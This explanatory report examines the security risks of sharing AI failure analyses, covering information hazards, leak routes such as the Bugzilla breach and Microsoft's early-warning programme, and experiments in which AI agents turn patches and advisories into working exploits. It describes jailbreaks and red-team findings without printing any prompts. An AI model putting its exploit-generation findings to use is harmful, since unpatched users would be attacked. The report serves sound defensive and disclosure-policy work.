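# Information-security risks of sharing AI incident reports, post-mortems and red-team findings between developers

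## What failure analyses contain and how sharing them can help an attacker

A failure analysis is any document that explains how an AI system failed, or how someone made it fail. Developers, outside researchers and public bodies write them after accidents, break-ins and planned attempts to make a model misbehave. Many AI systems are similar in design and training, so a failure in one company's model can recur in another's. A developer who reads about the failure early can fix the problem before it does damage. The same document can also help an attacker cause the failure on purpose, or help a competitor build a more capable system.

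The three main kinds of failure analysis are incident reports, post-mortems and red-team findings. In an incident report, a developer notifies an authority, an affected party or other developers that a harmful or unsafe event has occurred. A post-mortem comes later and describes the incident's causes, course and remedies. A red-team finding is a weakness that people or automated systems discovered by deliberately trying to make a model or a safeguard fail. A typical example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Any of the three may also cover a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

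Public collections cover only part of this material. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and notes that databases use different criteria for what qualifies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found that the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports but left out near misses and vulnerabilities.

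Kolt and colleagues also list what developers could share. For incidents, the list includes the actors involved, the causes and the response. For safety evaluations, it includes the underlying code and data and, in their biosecurity example, the methods testers used to draw out a model's abilities. Some red-team findings come with a proof of concept, which is code or inputs that demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. Nearly every part of such a document could help an attacker as well as a defender.

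| Part of the document | Usual place | Use to a developer making repairs | Use to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Incident report, post-mortem | Checking its own records for the same sequence | Learning how long detection took |
| Root cause | Post-mortem | Looking for the same weakness at home | Learning what sort of weakness to look for |
| Prompts | Red-team finding, post-mortem | Testing and retraining a model | Reusing or adapting them |
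| Logs | Post-mortem | Building detection rules | Learning what the monitoring misses |
| Proof of concept | Red-team finding | Confirming the flaw and checking the repair | Running the attack without understanding it |
| Model capabilities | Red-team finding | Judging how bad the failure could get | Learning what a model can do, and perhaps how it came to do it |
| Remedies | Post-mortem | Copying the repair | Planning a way around it, or copying a training technique |

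Failure analyses can contain both fix-relevant detail, which a recipient needs to detect, repair or prevent the failure, and capability-relevant detail, which would let a recipient reproduce the attack or build a more capable system. Often the same sentence contains both, so an editor can't remove one and share the other. A description of a defence can also help an attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the team behind Grover, a research model that generates fake news articles. When the team used its own detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, which is a reason not to share the detector.

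### Sharing, reporting and response

How far a failure analysis travels depends partly on why its author sent it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates three activities that people often lump together:

- Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, aims at preventing future trouble, and depends heavily on trust. The Forum's own voluntary agreement among its members is of this type.
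- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, usually because a law or order requires it, and within a set period after the event.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it while it is still going on.

The Forum's "incident reporting" is narrower than the everyday sense of an incident report, which may also go to customers or other companies.

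The distinction between sharing, reporting and response matters for information security because each leaves copies of the material with different people. Sharing gives copies to competitors, while reporting gives them to a government office, which handles them under its own rules for files. Even response, which looks internal, can involve the outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors whom the Forum lists among those a developer may bring in, and they see the rawest material.

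The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should share near misses through voluntary channels. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This argument is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency.

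### Information hazards and two kinds of transfer

Failure analyses are dual-use, meaning that the same information can serve beneficial or harmful purposes (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*). Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named the general problem an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where that information may do harm or help someone do harm. A vague or mistaken post-mortem is not much use to an attacker, so the hazard grows as the analysis becomes more accurate and specific.

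Three of the information hazards Bostrom distinguishes fit failure analyses well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the exact text of a working jailbreak. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to one option among many, even one already public, and so saves an adversary the search. Cutting the prompts out of a red-team finding removes the data hazard, but readers still learn that this sort of attack works (an idea hazard) and which model it works on (an attention hazard). Redaction can make the attention hazard worse. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary infers that the hidden information is worth having. He only catalogues these hazards, however, and deliberately does not assess how common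 or serious they are.

His typology also separates two dangers that arguments about disclosure tend to confuse. He calls it an enemy hazard when information strengthens someone who may want to hurt us, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. A failure analysis can create the first by giving attack knowledge to a malicious user, and the second by giving research knowledge to a rival developer.

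Attack knowledge and research knowledge need different precautions. Attack knowledge is mostly in prompts, proofs of concept and descriptions of weak points, and it loses most of its value once everyone has repaired the flaw. Research knowledge is in the explanation of how the developer trained the model, what it found the model could do and which techniques corrected it. A rival developer can still use this knowledge after the flaw is repaired. The rival is often an intended recipient of the report, so keeping outsiders away does not prevent this transfer.

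Kolt and colleagues propose giving different information to different recipients. Governments would get everything. Other developers would get information on risks, harms and mitigations, so an incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. They concede that it is hard to separate what should be shared with developers from what should be withheld, because a technique for controlling a model's behavior is both a safety measure and an advance in what the developer can build. Explaining why the model failed can also require the training details that this scheme removes.

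Wasil and colleagues think the second transfer is a safety problem, not just a commercial one. They argue that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the remaining 10% may be the most likely to deploy something dangerous, so indiscriminate release favours incautious groups. Their argument concerns research and models in general, and they acknowledge that it depends on the leading developers being the responsible ones. A company can also cite safety when it mainly wants to protect its lead. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a good reason to ask who decides what counts as sensitive.

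### How the document reaches the wrong people

An unintended recipient is anyone who obtains a failure analysis without its author meaning them to. There are five main routes.

Insiders are the most direct way for an attacker to get failure analyses. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of expert opinion on protecting AI systems, mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States. It does not describe either case as a theft of failure analyses, but someone who can copy chip designs can presumably copy a post-mortem too.

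A breach of the place where an organisation stores its flaw reports gives an outsider the whole collection at once. The best-documented example comes from ordinary software. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) describes how an attacker got into the system where the maker of the Firefox browser tracks its bugs, using the password of a privileged user who had apparently used the same one on another site that suffered a breach. The attacker had access from at least September 2014, and possibly a year earlier, and opened 185 non-public entries. Of these, 53 described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them in the released browser by the time the attacker read the entry. That left ten:

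| Time from the attacker's access to the fix | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Already fixed | 43 |
| Under 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Someone used one of the ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla believed that the information used in the attack came from the stolen entries. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the others, though this doesn't prove that nobody did. It then required two-factor login and reduced the number of privileged accounts and what each could see. Most of the severe entries were almost useless to the thief because Mozilla had fixed those flaws promptly, so the danger came from the few that stayed open for months.

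State-backed hackers stole details of vulnerabilities that the security company F5 was still working on and some of its source code, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). A shared AI incident repository would hold many companies' unfixed flaws in one place, and Gekker and colleagues advise treating any such system as a high-value asset.

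A document can spread without a break-in when a legitimate recipient forwards it to a contractor, colleague or customer, and the author loses track of it. Two common safeguards are an embargo, which bars recipients from passing the information on for an agreed period, and a use restriction, a contract term that limits what they may do with it. Both rely on recipients keeping their promises. They give the author someone to blame or sue if a promise is broken, and they work best on recipients who have something to lose.

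A court, regulator or legislature can order even an honest developer to hand over its documents, and can order the same of anyone who holds a copy. Copies held by a government office may also be subject to public-records requests.

Publication is the route to attackers that an author chooses, usually with other readers in mind, and it cannot be reversed. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, treated every disclosure decision as permanent and judged each item by the worst realistic harm it could do. Wasil and colleagues conclude from this that waiting has an advantage under deep uncertainty, because a developer who withholds information today can still publish it later. The consequences of waiting are harder to reverse, though, since another developer's users may suffer the same failure in the meantime.

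### The case for telling others, and the case against

Much of the case for disclosure rests on transferable flaws, which are weaknesses found in one system that also affect others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may carry over between models, so several parties can help fix them. However, Gekker and colleagues report that failures discovered by one organisation often stay unknown to others until they recur. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of flaw reporting, found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw.

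The other argument for sharing is that attackers often already know about the flaws. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing AI systems, argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. It addresses the risk of publishing through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline.

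Shevlane and Dafoe accept most of the case for publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the same case holds outside software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was for each building to give up its master-key system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse frequently exploits social habits that are just as hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

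They were writing in 2020 about research that people could misuse, mainly text generators that worked as designed. Their pessimism applies only partly to failure analyses, which concern defects in the AI system itself, because at least some defects have a technical remedy. How far it applies depends on where the model runs. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter for every user at once, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and keep. Maple and colleagues give this as a reason for extra caution, and their results suggest how long known attacks can keep working. When they applied jailbreaks already in circulation to eight open-weight models, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. However, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, and the automated grader's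 error rate was still above target.

Maple and colleagues asked whether each piece of information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They therefore published overall scores and broad attack categories but withheld the prompts, templates and code, which authorised auditors and researchers can still examine. This is managed access, in which material is released only to vetted applicants, under conditions, and often in tiers by level of hazard. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar approach. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact parameter values, which are more sensitive and transfer less well. If the same is true of failure analyses, leaving out the exact details can remove much of the danger while losing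 only some of the benefit.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about:

net value = n·v − p·(1−r)·h·w

In this formula, n is the number of developers who receive the analysis and can act on it, and v is what each gains from the fix. An attacker obtains the detail with probability p and would have found it anyway with probability r. Attacks cause harm h per week, and w is the number of weeks until fixes are in place. The figures below are all invented and describe a red-team finding sent to five developers, with and without its proof of concept.

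| | With proof of concept | Without |
|---|---|---|
| n | 5 | 5 |
| v | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| p | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| h | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| w | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit, n·v | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Expected harm, p·(1−r)·h·w | $1,800,000 | $600,000 |
| Net value | −$300,000 | +$600,000 |

Removing the proof of concept lowers p because an attacker who obtains the document must still reconstruct the working attack, and some will fail. It also lowers h because fewer people can use what remains. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves, and note that ready-made exploit code widens the zone to include people with hardly any skill.

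This lowers v, since each developer now has to build its own test to confirm the flaw and check the repair. The loss may be smaller than it looks. Maple and colleagues point out that developers who have the exact test prompts can tune a model against them without making it more robust in general, in which case part of the $300,000 was never a real benefit.

The benefit of sharing equals the expected harm when the repair delay is w = n·v / (p·(1−r)·h). This is 1,500,000 / 180,000, or about 8.3 weeks, for the full document, and 1,200,000 / 60,000, or 20 weeks, for the shortened version without the proof of concept. If everyone can repair the flaw in under two and a half weeks, the full document is the better one to send, because its extra $300,000 of benefit outweighs its extra $120,000 of harm a week. The shortened version is better for delays between two and a half and 20 weeks, and beyond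 20 weeks the expected harm of sending either version exceeds the benefit. For comparison, Mozilla's three slowest repairs came roughly 19, 22 and 48 weeks after the attacker had read about the flaws, and an open-weight model may never be repaired.

The other quantities have thresholds too. With a ten-week delay, sending the full document breaks even at r = 0.5, so two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one puts r at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and should leave out the possibility that another team will publish soon anyway, which would otherwise be a reason to raise r.

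Sharing with more developers can reduce the loss, or even turn it into a gain, if all of them can use the fix. Suppose p = 0.3 because each of the five developers has an independent 7% chance of leaking the full document. With ten developers, p rises to 0.51 but the loss shrinks to about $60,000. With twenty, p is 0.76 and the loss becomes a gain of about $1.4 million, because each developer adds to the benefit but the secret can be leaked only once. If the original five are instead joined by five who cannot use the fix, the loss grows to nearly $1.6 million.

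The calculation has no term for research knowledge reaching a rival. That loss continues after the fixes arrive, so it would need a separate estimate. The result also depends mostly on the lower values of p and h after redaction, which were guesses about how easily an attacker could rebuild a missing proof of concept from the rest of the document. Researchers have measured this for ordinary software flaws.

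## From published fix to working attack: software advisories and AI agents

When a software company repairs a security flaw, it usually publishes a patch, which is the changed code, and an advisory, a short notice listing the affected product, the type of flaw and its severity. Most flaws also get an identifier in CVE, a public catalogue. Defenders need this information to update their systems, but attackers can use it to build an exploit, a working attack on the flaw. Many computers keep running the old version for days or months, which leaves them open to such attacks. Security researchers call a published flaw an N-day, and one that the software's maintainers don't know about yet a zero-day.

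N-days (publicly disclosed vulnerabilities) are convenient for measuring how much a failure analysis helps an attacker. A researcher can give an AI agent the patch, the advisory, both or neither, and count how often it exploits the vulnerability.

### Why a patch gives away the flaw

Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see what changed. If the new version rejects very long file names, the old one probably mishandled them. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this reasoning in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their system found the checks that a patch had added, worked out inputs that would fail them, and confirmed that the old program handled those inputs unsafely. It succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes. At the time, about a day passed before 80% of the computers using Windows Update had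 checked for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has the patch also has an exploit.

The method only covered flaws in how a program checks its input that were patched by adding a check. It also counted any unsafe behaviour as an exploit, even a crash. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a fully working attack takes many steps and that the system automated one of them. The criticism was fair, and the difference between a crash and a usable attack also matters for the newer experiments.

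### With the advisory and without it

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five tries, and 40% of individual tries succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models and two standard scanning tools exploited none, even with the description. A successful attack cost about $8.80, compared with the team's estimate of $25 for a human expert.

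The gap between 87% with the description and 7% without it only partly reflects the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them, so the description must also have helped after the agent knew where to look. The agent could also search the web, and a description makes a good search query. With only 15 flaws, each one moves the result by almost seven percentage points. The experiment also compared a full description with none, whereas a developer who redacts a report wants to know how much a partial description helps an attacker.

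In 2025 the in-between case still looked hard for agents. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested 20 agents on three flaws, then the best three agents on 80 flaws. They handled simple flaws in software libraries, but consistently failed when they had to set up several components and log in, and did poorly when the information was incomplete.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring redaction. The researchers collected 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that were already known to be exploitable. They gave each patch to an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which had no internet access and had to produce a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched kernel. It succeeded on 56 flaws. The average across all 100, including failures, was $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. Repeated attempts at the failures raised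 the total to 64.

The team then removed the programmer's description of each fix and left only the changed code:

| What the description disclosed | Flaws | Reproduced with description | Reproduced without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a flaw anyone could trigger | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| A flaw, but no steps to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 |
| Steps to trigger it | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 39 |

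The agent reproduced 56 flaws with the text descriptions and still reproduced 39 from the code alone. A second run with the descriptions intact gave 52, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Most of the drop came from removing descriptions that acknowledged a flaw without saying how to trigger it, which is roughly what a careful editor would leave in a redacted report.

These figures also allow a rough check on the guess, in the previous section's worked example, that removing a proof of concept would lower an attacker's chance of success by a third. If an attacker with the proof of concept always succeeds, and one who has to rebuild it succeeds 64% of the time, the reduction is 36%.

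Removing the proof of concept hinders stronger models less. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested models from Anthropic, where they work, on 18 patches for the Firefox browser. The models received the changed code, the component's name and a severity rating, but no advisory. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, produced crashes for 14 of the 18 patches, so removing the proof of concept would have lowered its chances of producing a crash by only about 22%. It turned eight of the crashes into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users was 19 days for these patches.

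For 21 Windows flaws, the model worked from the advisory, the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of that program, without the source code. It triggered crashes using 18 of the flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered crashes using 13 of those.

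The Firefox tests covered one component in isolation, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences, find targets and avoid detection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful. Even so, its models' results improved sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 produced crashes for two of the Firefox patches and Opus 4.8 for 11, though Opus 4.8 produced only two exploits.

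A much cheaper model can reproduce flaws when more information is already public. In *NICE* (2026), an inexpensive DeepSeek model received only a flaw's CVE identifier and had to build a complete, repeatable demonstration of the flaw. An independent evaluator accepted its demonstrations for 60 of 110 flaws, at an average cost of $0.73 per flaw. The agent could study proofs of concept that others had published, so the result is better evidence of the cost of assembling public material than of what an advisory alone reveals.

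AI agents can sometimes turn a hint about a software flaw into a working attack. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, shared a fix for a piece of web software, and about ten minutes later his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw, according to Willison (2026). Madhavapeddy then tried the attack with AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, as the newsletter tl;dr sec reports. This was only one flaw, tested by someone who knew the code well, but it is a good example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the agent needed little more than a pointer to the flaw.

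### How soon attackers use a published flaw

These experiments measure what attackers could do, but records of real attacks show a slower change. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication, too early for an advisory to have helped the attackers, fell from 29% to about 23%. For almost 30% of the flaws, the first evidence came more than a year after publication. Roughly 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within a month of publication, in line with the figures for 2024 and 2025.

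The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, reports a much more alarming figure. Its mean time from disclosure to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. The Clock only includes flaws that attackers are known to have used. If it groups them by year of disclosure, as its charts suggest, a flaw disclosed in 2026 and first exploited in 2028 is missing from the current 2026 average, which makes exploitation look faster than it will once later cases are counted. VulnCheck's figure is safer to use because it groups flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared, which avoids this problem.

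Google's figures suggest that published information is becoming more useful to attackers. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Its researchers attribute most of the growth to N-days and think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and advisories. One group exploited a flaw in remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. But attackers seem to ignore most flaws, even though exploits have become cheap to make. They used only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, or about one in 431.

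### When the attacker needs no advisory

An advisory is less useful to an attacker whose model can find the flaw unaided. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced the model and Project Glasswing, an effort to use it to secure critical software. One search of the operating system OpenBSD produced several dozen findings in 1,000 runs for under $20,000, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. That is a few hundred dollars per finding. Mythos Preview also produced crashes on Windows, starting from a patch and an advisory, for about $120 each. The two operating systems are too different for a close comparison, but neither amount would stop a serious attacker.

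Independent discovery also undermines secrecy. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but it lasted only hours because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw.

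In the worked example, this raises r, the probability that the attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the expected harm of sharing by two-thirds. The attacks still happen, but sharing no longer causes most of them, and developers who haven't heard about the flaw are left exposed with no benefit in return.

It is harder to say how far r has risen. Unlike an open-ended search, an advisory still gives an attacker a flaw that the vendor has confirmed, in a product the attacker may already want to break into. Google's researchers think N-days account for most of the recent growth in attacks, whereas one would expect zero-days to do so if unaided discovery had made advisories worthless. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for other flaws. The counterpoint is strongest for popular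 software that many people are scanning with similar models, and weaker for obscure systems and for flaws that take unusual access to find.

### Akrites

Because vulnerabilities have become easier to find, open-source maintainers also now receive more security reports than they can handle. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something worth looking at.

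On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites with technology companies, banks and AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Akrites has a shared security incident response team and a single process for coordinated disclosure. The team receives reports, removes duplicates, assigns people to each case, works on a fix with the project's maintainers, contacts affected organisations and prepares the advisory. If an important package no longer has a maintainer, Akrites will write the fix itself.

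The open letter from Akrites' founders, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, argues that each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Akrites therefore starts every report at the most restricted level of the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of labels for who may see a document, and only the assigned case team can open it (The Decoder, *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*).

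The letter also says that Akrites will judge itself by how many systems install a patch, because attackers can use AI to work backwards from it once it is published. Publishing the patch without mentioning security would not solve this. OpenNET's *Проект Akrites для координации оперативного устранения уязвимостей* points out that users may ignore an update that looks routine while attackers analyse it. The Linux experiment supports the point, since the agent reproduced six of the 13 flaws whose descriptions gave no hint of a security problem.

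Akrites instead plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes before the advisory appears, according to ITmedia's *「AIによる攻撃からOSSを守れ」ビッグテックや金融、通信企業が取り組むAkritesプロジェクトとは*. This protects the most important systems first, but it gives the patch to more people while everyone else is still exposed. By Brumley and colleagues' reasoning, each recipient could use the patch to build an exploit. The plan therefore depends on no recipient leaking the patch, and Microsoft's early-warning programme has the same problem.

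In August 2026 the platform was still in preparation. Members were about to test its security, and Akrites expected it to start taking automated reports in September. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Akrites's chief technology officer had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. That share is a crude measure of how often different people find the same flaw, and it covers only those who report what they find. Patching now lags behind discovery. At the launch, the head of the security company Endor Labs said that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months.

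### Where AI models differ from software

Some AI system failures fit the software pattern exactly. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software, such as the frameworks that connect models to other tools and the programs that run models on servers. Most are ordinary coding errors that a patch can remove.

A weakness in a trained model differs from a software bug because there is often no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, but a jailbreak that used to work every time may then work one time in 20, or work again after some rewording. In the Firefox tests, a proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and not the new one. Few repairs to a model's behaviour would produce such a clear difference between versions.

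A company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't give users a copy of the repaired model, so an attacker can't compare the old and new versions as they could with a software patch. The written analysis of the flaw therefore becomes the main thing to protect. It also stays dangerous for longer than a software advisory, because a description of a jailbreak may remain useful for as long as the model is in use or other developers' models share the weakness.

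## Microsoft's early-warning programme and the question of leaks

One way to protect a written analysis is to send it only to vetted companies, shortly before everyone else learns of the flaw. Microsoft has done this since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Its members make security products such as antivirus software and firewalls. They use the advance notice to write signatures, the rules their products use to recognise attacks, so that customers have some protection before they install Microsoft's monthly patches. According to Microsoft's *Security Through Collaboration*, which announced the programme, attackers were building exploits much faster than before and security companies needed extra time.

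By 2025 MAPP had around 100 members, 19 of them Chinese, by the count in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

### Admission, notice and contract

An applicant to the programme must sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, write its own signatures, and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe until publication. It can't sell attack tools, even those that companies buy to test their own defences. It signs a non-disclosure agreement and a separate programme agreement, and must tell Microsoft about any duty it has to report vulnerabilities to third parties. After each monthly release, members report on how useful the data was and which flaws they protected customers against. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short. The contract also prohibits taking part in attacks, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access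 for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

According to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*, members in 2012 received an explanation of each flaw, the steps to trigger it, advice on detecting it and a proof-of-concept file. This was nearly everything an attacker would want. Microsoft now sends technical details, malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, and only occasionally includes a proof of concept.

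The amount of notice has varied. In 2025 most members had 24 hours and a small vetted group had up to two weeks. Microsoft's current terms set out four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose national law makes them report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
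| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft's description puts new members with no reporting duty in the Entry tier in one passage and in Entry+ in another. Either way, a member's tier depends on its record and legal position, not on how dangerous a particular flaw is.

### The confirmed leak of 2012

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that details of the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

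The leak had several possible sources. Luigi Auriemma, an Italian researcher, had found the flaw in 2011 and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, a business that buys flaws and reports them to the software's maker. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, Auriemma denied leaking it, and the Initiative was certain that it had not leaked it either. Auriemma suspected a MAPP member or someone inside Microsoft, according to Vulners. About two months after the leak, Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firewall maker, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls, but did not explain how it had identified the company.

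This is the only leak from a named member that Microsoft has confirmed in these cases. It was relatively easy to investigate because the leaked material appeared in public, so Microsoft could compare it with what it had sent out. The patch was already available when Microsoft found the code, which limited the damage.

The evidence is much weaker in the next case. In 2021 a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium attacked Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, around the world. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese companies in the programme of leaking information about the Exchange flaws. The reports do not name the companies or cite any finding by Microsoft, so this does not count as a second confirmed leak.

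### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In 2025 attackers breached more than 400 organisations that ran it on their own servers, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP, its early-warning programme.

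| Date in 2025 | Disclosure and repair | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | A researcher demonstrates the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin | |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members | |
| 3 July | Second notice | |
| 7 July | Third notice | First known attempts |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete | |
| 18 July | | One group begins deploying ransomware |
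| 19 July | Microsoft warns of active attacks | |

BornCity cites Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, by then part of the security company Trend Micro, for the notice dates. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier and attributes the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The security company Check Point also saw attempts on 7 July, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

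Experts who spoke to The Wire China found it suspicious that the attacks began when they did and that several groups attacked at once. The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. If an attacker who knew nothing of the notices was equally likely to start on any of the roughly 53 days between the contest and the patch, the chance of starting on the last day was about 2%, but the chance of starting after the first notice was 26%. So the date is a striking coincidence only if the leak came from the third notice, which would have left the attackers a few hours to build and launch an attack. A leak from an earlier notice would have given them enough time, but then the date is weak evidence.

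Microsoft sent the three notices 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, and these intervals resemble the notice periods it gives to different groups of members. If the notices followed those periods, most members heard only on 7 July, and a leak before then would have had to come from the companies Microsoft trusted most. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese members had "at least 24 hours" of notice, which doesn't show whether any of them were among those companies.

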